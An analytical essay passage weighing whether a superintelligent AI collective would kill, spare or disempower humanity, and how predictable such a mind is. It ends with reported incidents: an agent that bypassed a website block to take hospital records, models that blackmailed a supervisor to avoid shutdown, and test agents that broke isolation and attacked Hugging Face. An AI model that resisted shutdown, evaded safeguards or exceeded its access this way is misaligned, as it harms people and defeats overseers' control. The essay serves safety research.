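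Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could sell their labor because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would need a full hour but charge only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, because controlling repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes.

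Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage takes the workers' existence for granted. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many owners found that a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often gained more by taking the land. A collective would compare what people produce with what it could make from the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

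Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. Their scheme works if the collective is short of something that people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, they write, it has an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The scheme also fails if the collective can win with very little effort or loss and has no use for human work. They argue that only an extremely powerful system would reach that point, and that even some superintelligent systems might not.

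Trade could also help a collective reach the point where it no longer needs humans. An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and by then it might be unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also cite evidence that trade makes conflict less likely among people. In one experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in such studies could not easily do without each other or win a war with few losses, so the evidence applies mainly to collectives that are still in a similar position.

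### Making an attack more expensive

Deterrence raises an attacker's losses from fighting. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand", named after a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A similar system might destroy chip factories and data centres if AI systems seized control. In the first example, attacking was worth 0.8 and peace 0.6. If the dead hand raised the losses from fighting from 0.1 to 0.4, attacking would be worth 0.5 and the collective would do better to keep the peace.

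However, a superintelligent collective might be able to find such a system and disable it first. The system might also go off by accident, which would give the collective another reason to disable it. A threat works only on someone who has something to lose, so a penalty for misbehaving today will do little to deter an AI that expects its owner to delete it tomorrow. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights before imposing duties, so that an AI has property and future income that a court could take away.

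### Staying out of each other's way

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez finds that species and human groups with conflicting interests usually end up living together, in three common patterns. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents instead of the young. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often, one side hardly notices the other, as with people and most plankton. He expects AI and humans to settle into some mixture of the three, because an AI that becomes better at killing people also becomes better at avoiding them and working with them.

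The examples show that conflicting interests often don't lead to extermination, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a survey of living species leaves out those that people have already wiped out. Brennan-Marquez notes that indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest plants and animals. Jellyfish also can't build a rival species or cut off our electricity, whereas humans might be able to do the equivalent to AI agents. If greater ability makes both killing and avoidance easier, the choice depends on which becomes easier faster, and Brennan-Marquez gives no reason to think that it would be avoidance.

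Not all of these peaceful outcomes would be pleasant. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might "farm" humans much as people keep cats, and argues that this would not necessarily be a catastrophe. In this report, it would count as disempowerment.

A collective could also act only against the few people able to interfere with it and leave the rest alone. Clark argues that even an AI that sincerely wanted people to be well would have a reason to do this. Killing humanity would defeat its goal, but quietly influencing the few people who can override it would barely reduce human welfare. The officials who approve its plans might keep their positions but never reject a plan. Clark makes an exception for an AI that is unsure of its goals or expects to make mistakes, since it would benefit from having people who can correct it.

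### Leaving for space

Space contains far more energy and material than the Earth, so a collective might leave us here and get what it needs elsewhere. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to us can use both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as it gains more resources from the Earth than it uses to extract them.

Going to space may not take the collective away from us either. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that mass could in principle be turned into computers. A collective that wanted as much energy as possible might also build a Dyson sphere, which would surround the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth would then freeze unless the collective left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

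The gap would be very small. From the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere of that size, so the Earth receives this fraction of it:

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that giving up even this small share would leave the collective with less energy. He applies the same fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets about $77. Arnault would never miss the money, but that doesn't mean he will send it to you. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system can't save humanity by itself, because the collective must also want to let the sunlight reach Earth.

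Critics answered that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate, which is more than a million times $77. Others replied that he gives it to causes he has chosen, not to arbitrary strangers. Humans have a better claim on a collective's attention than a stranger has on Arnault's, since they created it and already live on Earth. Whether that would matter to the collective depends on what it cares about.

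The argument also assumes that the collective wants so much energy that it would surround a star to collect it. A collective that needed only a few gigawatts would have no reason to do this. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to replace such easygoing systems with more driven ones, because those solve harder problems and make the companies more money.

### How much kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano sees some reason for hope in how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that killing them would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow its industry by about a month. Humanity spends more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things that most people care little about, including respect for gods that most of them don't believe in. He argues that an AI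 that cared about people even that much would have enough reason to let them live.

Soares doubts that an AI would care about humans even a little, and thinks that making it do so is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether. He also warns that a slight concern for "something like humans" might not help us, because the AI could satisfy it better by replacing us with a version it preferred. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

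Christiano answers that people care, at least slightly, about what actual cows want, not only about having some ideal cow-like creature in the field. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have been able to observe, and he estimates that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker beings. One species is a small sample, but it is some evidence that such concern is not extremely rare. Heylighen's argument about human writing also supports Christiano's view. A faint trace of human values might be enough if sparing humans took only a billionth of the AIs' resources, though the argument did not show that language models would reliably act on those values.

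Many people dislike the suffering of chickens in factory farms but still buy the cheaper eggs. Slight concern for others stops people from doing harm when they have almost nothing to gain by it, but often fails to stop them when the gain is noticeable.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of AI systems' eventual resources. Even a very weak motive to spare them might therefore be enough to prevent deaths that were only a side effect of industrial expansion, such as those caused by overheating the planet. It would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover or to restrain an AI that had a reason to want people dead.

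Levin objects in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back before the collective's industry killed them. If so, the collective could not build over the Earth and let people die as a by-product, but would have to stop expanding, subdue them or fight them. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

The most dangerous time may therefore be while the collective is still weak. Christiano thinks a weaker AI might threaten people and carry out the threats to make them give in, or might be able to make itself safe only by killing them. Even a strong collective would face the risk that people would build a rival, and Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching everyone forever. Another commenter replied that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using few resources compared with those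 needed to keep the human alive. This would end human freedom to build AI, and probably much other freedom, but it would remove one of the main reasons for killing people.

### Whether the agents would act together

The comparison so far assumes that the collective decides as one agent. If its members decide separately, a plot against humanity also needs enough of them to take part.

Suppose a plot needs ten agents and each would join with a probability of 0.95. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten join is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 agents, it falls to 0.6%. Large conspiracies among people tend to fail for the same reason, since any one person can go to the police.

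This can reverse the answer to the first example, where peace was worth 0.6. If the plot needs all ten agents to join, the chance of winning falls from 0.9 to about 0.54. After subtracting the 0.1 loss from attacking, an attack is worth about 0.44, so peace is better.

The assumption of independence fails for copies of one model. For them, 0.95 may be the probability that the model is disposed to join such a plot, in which case either all ten copies join or none do. The chance that they all take part is then 95%, and it would be the same for a thousand copies. Attacking is now worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.1, or about 0.76, so the collective attacks. Salib and Goldstein treat copies with identical goals that can coordinate as a single decision-maker. Real copies are less uniform, so they would fall somewhere between independent agents and a single decision-maker.

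A plot's chance of success also depends on what agents do after refusing to join. If the plot needs any eight of the ten and those who refuse keep quiet, independent agents have a 99% chance of getting enough members. If those who refuse warn humans, a single warning may stop the plot. Developers therefore have reason to use different models to check one another and to make it easy for agents to report what they have seen.

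Rivalry between agents that serve different owners might also protect humans. An AI that used its resources to fight humanity would be more vulnerable to its competitors, some of which might side with the humans. It might also want a reputation for keeping its agreements. Humans would be more useful allies if they still controlled chips, electricity or weapons.

Rivalry between AI systems could just as well kill us. Christiano considers war between them the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. In peacetime, sparing humanity would take only a billionth of the AI systems' resources, and finishing their industry a few days sooner would be worth almost nothing to them as a whole. In a war, those few days could decide which side wins, so each side might strip the Earth of whatever it needed, even if both would have preferred to spare it.

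Rival AI systems might also make peace with each other at our expense. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post compares them to the colonial powers, which conquered much of the world despite constantly fighting one another. Others replied that AI systems might find it no easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, especially if humans had AI systems negotiating for them. Colonial history partly supports both sides. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of local allies, so he had reason to bargain with a weaker people, but the alliance did not keep their country independent.

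### Small changes that reverse the answer

A forecast of peace is hardest to defend when the collective is united and almost certain to win. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.999 and fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.001, so attacking is worth 0.998. The table shows how its best choice changes with the terms of peace.

| Terms of peace | Value of peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep 5% of what the collective wants | 0.95 | Attack |
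| Humans keep a billionth | 0.999999999 | Peace |
| Humans keep a billionth, with a 1% chance that they build a rival AI that takes everything | about 0.99 | Attack |
| The same, but inspections cut that chance to 0.1% | about 0.999 | Peace |

People who expect elimination tend to picture the first or third case, while those who expect to be left alone tend to picture the second. Both groups can agree that the collective is superintelligent, selfish and nearly unbeatable, and still disagree about what it would do because of differences of a few hundredths or less in its prospects. Nobody can measure a future collective's prospects that precisely.

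A modest concern for human life would matter more than most of these differences. If the collective counted killing people as a loss of even 0.01, a war of elimination would be worth 0.988, and the collective would choose peace in every case except the first. But if it could take control without killing anyone, this concern would not apply. It would then still do better by attacking in the third case, which would leave people alive but without power.

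## Working out what can be predicted about a mind smarter than ours

If a change of a few hundredths in a collective's prospects can change its best choice from war to peace, nobody can forecast exactly what it would do. Some people go further and say that we can't predict anything about a mind much smarter than ours. Whether they are right depends on whether we want to predict the agent's moves (the particular steps it takes), the outcome of those moves, or the aims behind them. Someone who can't predict the moves can still be very good at predicting the outcome.

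### Losing to a stronger chess player

Suppose a club player faces a grandmaster rated 800 points higher. The club player can't foresee the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play like a grandmaster, but can easily foresee the result. Chess uses a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, in which a player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

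D is the opponent's lead in rating points, and E is the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. FIDE, the international chess federation, has described this formula as a close approximation to the tables it uses. For a lead of 800 points, 10<sup>800/400</sup> is 100, so the club player's expected score is 1/101, or about 1%.

Weaker players do slightly better in practice than the formula predicts. As Friedel reports in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (2025), the statistician Jeff Sonas looked at 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The weaker players scored 3.5%, while the formula gives at most about 3% for gaps that large. Predicting a win for the stronger player would still have been right nearly every time.

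This forecast works only because we know the grandmaster wants to win. If the grandmaster were letting a nephew win, the formula would be useless. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can be confident of reaching the airport because you know your friend wants to get you there and can drive. One reader compared this to a thermostat set to 20°C, which lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

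The wiki article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show how much knowing a program's aim adds to a forecast of its moves. You assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move that looks bad is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, you have probably missed something.

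Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess comparison to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of their book's online supplement. They argue that the smarter an AI system is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it is steering towards. That seems right, but it doesn't identify the destination. In chess, one player's win is always the other's loss, whereas a superintelligent collective could get everything it wanted without humans losing anything, if it wanted the right things. The comparison therefore supports predicting that the collective would succeed, but we need to know its aims before we can say what its success would mean for us.

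### The wall across the future

The idea that superhuman minds are unpredictable owes much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge (1993) turned this experience into a claim about history in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also described a collective route, in which large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.

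Vinge nevertheless made several guesses about a future with superhuman minds. He named human extinction as one possibility and kind treatment of unmodified humans as another. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. These guesses are consistent with Campbell's letter, which was about the difficulty of writing a character's every word and decision. A forecaster can sometimes predict an outcome without that much detail.

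Bostrom and Michael Nielsen, both quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), thought Vinge had overstated the problem. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligent entity would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested working out which values the makers of the first superintelligence might plausibly have. For each set of values, there would be a world that satisfied it as fully as possible, and the future would probably settle into one of these few worlds. This assumes that the makers succeed in passing on their values. Nielsen proposed starting with the laws of physics, which rule out some futures however intelligent anyone becomes.

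Yudkowsky and others who developed his ideas kept a narrower version of Vinge's claim. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in areas too complicated for perfect play. This restriction excludes simple games like noughts and crosses, where a child can predict that even a superintelligent opponent will block a line of two. *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

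But the real world is much less confined than a chessboard. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't tip the board over. Nobody could be that sure of the limits on a superintelligent collective, because it might use facts that humans have not discovered. Humans might then be unable to plan a defence, just as a tenth-century general could not have planned one against aircraft.

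### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tried to prove that superintelligence is unpredictable. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligent system.
2. That person could then make the same decisions as the system.
3. That would make the person as smart as the system.
4. But a superintelligent system is, by definition, smarter than any person.
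5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step is the weakest. If a surgeon tells you that she will operate on Tuesday, you can predict her decision without knowing any surgery. You can also predict a decision by running the program that makes it. A reader of Arbital's article asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. In principle someone could, though it would take far too long and would not make that person a better chess player. With a fast enough computer, developers could run a copy of an AI system and watch what it chose. They would have to give the copy exactly the same information as the original, which is hard if the original is interacting with the outside world.

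Even if we accept every step, the argument shows only that nobody can predict all of a smarter system's decisions, because doing so would make them as smart as the system. Someone might still predict 99 out of 100. A beginner can often tell that a chess program will capture an undefended queen. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* states this limit in its subtitle, *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

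The argument also doesn't show that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want, though some people cite it for that. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee a system's specific actions "even if we know terminal goals of the system", so he allows that we might know those goals. He ends by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

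Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* discusses a later paper that applies the theorem to safety. The theorem only rules out procedures that work for every program, so it can still be possible to prove things about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will do that and stop. Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy reports that researchers could predict the large-scale behaviour of some such systems by ignoring the small details.

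In most versions of the claim that a superintelligent collective would eliminate humanity, killing humans is a step towards some other goal, so it may be hard to predict even if the final outcome isn't. A club player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster but not of losing the queen along the way, because grandmasters win in many different ways. Similarly, even if we knew a collective's aims and were sure that it would achieve them, we might not know whether it would kill anyone in the process. It might deal with us in some way that nobody has thought of. Bostrom accepts that we can predict that agents will pursue instrumental goals, but not the specific actions they will take.

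Defenders of the claim can answer that using all the Earth's matter and energy for almost any purpose would kill us. But we would have to know something about the collective's aims to know that it wants all of that matter and energy.

### Four ways to predict aims

If developers can reliably give a system the aim they choose, we can predict that aim by finding out who will build the system and what they want. Bostrom calls this predictability through design competence. He adds that a digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

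Developers don't yet have this competence, because different aims can earn the same rewards in training, as they did for the agent that repairs programs. Greater ability makes the problem worse by giving a system options it never had in training. For example, if an agent could never seize a power grid during training, it was never rewarded for choosing not to. Developers can simulate the opportunity, but a superintelligent system might recognise the simulation. If AI agents train their own successors, people may not know how those successors were trained.

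**Instrumental reasoning** is the only one of the four that Bostrom expects to become more useful as intelligence grows, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it. However, Tarsney's result suggests it predicts little about an agent with unknown goals unless near-absolute power is within reach. A more capable agent may also need things that are hard for us to guess, such as materials for a technology we haven't invented. Even the expectation that agents will preserve their final goals has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal.

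Judging an AI system by its past behaviour, which is mainly how we judge people, can mislead us. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation we have observed and differently in a new one.

The paper defines strong predictability as being able to rule out every decision an agent might make except one, and weak predictability as being able to rule out at least one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if we can rule out the dangerous decisions.

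Suppose an agent runs a data centre and has always accepted power cuts when a nearby town needed the electricity. It can now also buy power elsewhere or sabotage the town's supply. The table shows how good each option would look to the agent under different beliefs that fit its past behaviour.

| What the agent believes | Accept the cut | Buy power | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other power is cheap, and investigators would trace sabotage | 5 | 7 | 1 |
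| Other power is expensive, and investigators would trace sabotage | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Other power is expensive, and nobody could trace sabotage | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If only the first two rows are possible, we can rule out sabotage, because accepting the cut looks better than sabotage in both. This is only weak predictability, since we still don't know whether the agent will accept the cut or buy power. Once the third row is possible, we can't rule out anything. An agent that becomes clever enough to hide what it has done may therefore become less predictable even if its aims stay the same. When a collective first becomes able to defeat humanity, nobody will have observed how it behaves in that situation.

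**Inspecting the system's internals.** Deep Blue's programmers could look at how it chose its moves and tell that it would try to win. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggest that people could predict the consequences of running a smarter agent in the same way, by inspecting its design. Inspection would avoid the main weakness of relying on past behaviour, because it might reveal an aim before the agent had a chance to act on it.

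Researchers have to look for the aims of today's models among billions of numbers. A more capable system may use concepts that humans don't have, and it might learn to keep its plans in a form that inspectors would not recognise. Its makers would need inspection methods that improve as fast as it does. AI agents that build smarter successors will face the same problem, because they too will have to approve a design without knowing everything it will do. If they find a solution, people might be able to use it as well.

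### What a collective adds

Someone who knows each member of a group well can still be surprised by what the group does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists collusion, communication failures and conflict among the risks that arise when AI systems interact, even if each system is aligned on its own.

AI Impacts uses pinball to show how quickly a system can become unpredictable. Each time the ball hits a disc, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces, it has grown by 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, has then become about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disc. Nobody could predict the path any further, even with perfect knowledge of the machine. But a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we can still predict that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

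AI agents are harder to predict than pinballs because they can react to predictions about them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this reflexivity, and gives the example of "meme stock" companies, which took advantage of inflated expectations by selling new shares at high prices. It also argues that widespread use of capable AI systems will create unprecedented strategic situations, so past observations will be a poor guide to them. A superintelligent collective would face both problems too. If it planned to control humanity by predicting how people and other AI systems would respond, they might react to the plan in ways it had not foreseen.

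Large numbers can also make prediction easier. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will be close to half. Suppose that 10,000 agents each have a 30% chance of accepting some offer. If N is the number of agents, p is the chance that each accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the typical error in predicting the share that accepts is:

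√(p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N))

If the agents choose independently, ρ is 0 and the typical error is only about half a percentage point. If ρ is 0.1, the error is about 14 percentage points, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. A mixed population of agents serving rival owners may therefore be fairly predictable on average. Bostrom expected economic reasoning to explain some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents. Averaging helps much less with copies of one model, because their choices are likely to be correlated.

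A collective that is safe on average can also include a dangerous agent. If each of the 10,000 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of trying to sabotage a power station, the average agent would look very safe, but the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. For a group agent, the average may hardly matter, since the method of combining the members' views can produce a decision that none of them supports.

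### What follows if nobody can know

If a superintelligent collective's motives are completely unpredictable, we can't conclude that it will kill us, be kind to us or leave us alone. Someone who rejects every reassuring argument because the collective is too smart to understand can't consistently claim to know what it will do to us.

Some people argue that unpredictable motives would themselves be deadly. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and a collective that rebuilt the world for some random purpose would probably destroy those conditions. This argument assumes that the collective's aims are far-reaching and drawn more or less evenly from all possible aims. If we knew nothing about its motives, we would not know that either. Treating every relabelling of an agent's rewards as equally likely is a similar mistake.

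The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to argue that we have no idea how AI will turn out and that it will therefore be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future", and that we should "take the plunge".

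Alexander considers three ways to make sense of the argument and rejects them all, mostly by imagining a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. One is that things rarely kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. But no such ship has ever arrived, so there is no obvious record to consult. By Alexander's rough count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none of them killed everyone, which would put the risk at about 0%. But about a dozen times, an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that replaced it, which would put the risk at about 100%. Ignorance gives us no reason to choose one comparison over the other.

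Another reading is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, but imagining more possibilities doesn't make the ship safer. The last reading is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

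Alexander may be a little unfair to Cowen, whose main point could be that long chains of reasoning about unprecedented events are unreliable. That is a reason to put less trust in detailed predictions of doom, and equally in detailed predictions of safety. As a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI* said, radical uncertainty should moderate both optimism and pessimism.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a problem too. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. That rule would give 50% each to "The collective will kill us", "The collective will rule us" and "The collective will leave for space without harming us", but at most one of them can be the final outcome. Dividing the future into four equally likely outcomes would give each 25%. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the fault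 Alexander finds in the argument from many possible futures. His own estimate, a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, comes from thinking about the question and not from this rule.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad puts it on those who predict catastrophe, whereas Alexander denies that a lack of proof makes the chance zero. Both can be right, since we need evidence to say either that a collective would probably kill us or that it almost certainly wouldn't.

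People still have to decide what to do when the evidence runs out, and they use different rules for different decisions. Criminal courts acquit a defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt, because they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Drug regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Neither rule is an estimate of how likely guilt or harm is. Under the court's rule, a company could build a superintelligent collective unless critics proved it dangerous, while under the regulator's rule the company would have to prove it safe. Nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, which is a strong reason to prefer the regulator's rule. The main counterargument is that delay could also do permanent harm, because people might die of diseases that the collective would have learned to cure.

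## Reading the evidence from today's AI agents

Requiring companies to prove their systems are safe works only if some evidence could prove it. Nobody has a superintelligent collective to test, so for now the evidence has to come from weaker systems. Researchers can ask a model what it would do, measure its preferences, put it in a simulated conflict, or study real cases where agents did things their developers didn't want. Asking is the easiest method but reveals the least about motives.

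### Asking a model what it would do

When Thorstad put the cancer example to GPT-4o, he told it only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to give everyone tumours and said that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". It added the concern about suffering without being told to.

He also asked it about the agent that learned to collect keys and ignore chests. GPT-4o called this "an inefficient and suboptimal strategy", because the game gave points only for opened chests. Thorstad concludes that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to make such a mistake. That is plausible if the mistake comes from misunderstanding the game, but an agent could explain why its customer wants a working program and still aim only to make the tests pass.

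A model's answers may not match its conduct, just as many drivers who condemn texting at the wheel will still glance at a message when they are late. Thorstad names the harm and asks the model to judge it, but in a real task the harm may be one step among hundreds, and nobody asks the agent to judge it. An agent may also fail its task if it refuses to take a step, whereas a model loses nothing by refusing in a conversation.

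A case from June 2026 shows the gap in a real agent. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that tried to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, included repeated questions about whether its actions were "ethical". It then got past the block and downloaded 24 years of records.

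A model can also sound worse than it behaves. While training a version of its Astra model, OpenAI found notes the model had written for its future self, with instructions to feel "no obligation to be subservient". Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that this happened 27 times. An OpenAI researcher called that relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The notes closely resemble the prompts people write to get chatbots to break their rules, so the model may have been imitating those prompts. To find out whether the notes reflected a lasting aim, researchers would have to check whether the model behaved differently after reading them.

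### Measuring preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied more systematically whether models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. They checked whether a utility function could describe a model's choices across many scenarios. Such a function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the model prefers.

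Consistency is informative because random answers rarely produce it. Suppose a model compares three outcomes, two at a time. There are eight possible sets of answers, and six of them fit a ranking. The other two go in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and the share of possible answer sets that fit a ranking is:

10! / 2<sup>45</sup> ≈ 1 in 9.7 million

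A model that gave perfectly consistent answers about ten outcomes would almost certainly not be choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models appear to have more coherent preferences. They conclude that developers may need to change a model's values directly, because adjusting its outward behaviour may not be enough.

However, a model could be consistent because it has learned a consistent set of human opinions. Nearly everyone would rather have a headache than a broken leg, and a broken leg than a fatal illness, so a model that only repeated what people say would rank these three the same way. Comparisons that people have seldom written about are a better test. Even these measure only stated preferences, and a model that ranks human life above profit in a questionnaire may not do so when it runs a company.

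The finding does matter to Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power, which assumed an agent with consistent preferences. If models become more coherent as they become more capable, we can't dismiss that argument on the grounds that they are too incoherent to want anything. But the discursive dilemma has a counterpart for preferences, so coherent members can still form an incoherent collective. Suppose three agents rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is consistent, but different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

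### Simulated conflicts

Researchers can get closer to observing how a model behaves by giving it a job in an imaginary company and making its task conflict with somebody's interests. In one such simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and published the results in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. A version of that report, which appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), describes models that would normally refuse harmful requests but sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when pursuing their goals required it. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to someone's death.

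The behavior in these tests therefore closely resembles that of Heylighen's imaginary AI system, which might blackmail its user's boss. The results also make GPT-4o's answers less reassuring than Thorstad found them, because models that refuse a harmful request in conversation may still do something similar when doing so helps them complete a task.

The models in these tests did harm when their goals required it, so the results show only what a model might do when nothing milder would work. They don't show how often a real agent would be in that position, or whether a collective would prefer killing people to trading with, avoiding or controlling them.

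Researchers can learn more about a model's motive by changing one detail of the test at a time. Suppose a model blackmails a supervisor who plans to replace it. If it stops when the replacement would carry on the same project, it was probably protecting the project. If it continues, it may have been protecting itself. If it still resorts to blackmail when neither the model nor the project is threatened, neither explanation is enough, and the model might be playing a villain because the story seems to call for one.

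A model that detects a test may also behave better because its examiners will approve, or worse because nobody will be hurt. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated interactions. It cites work by Anthropic suggesting that models can become more harmful after repeated prompts that push them towards self-reflection or emotionally sensitive exchanges.

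### What 1,200 agents did together

Some of the most detailed evidence about groups of AI agents comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. Within days, hundreds were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

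OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR (an organisation that studies risks from AI systems) and one from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

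#### Why they attacked

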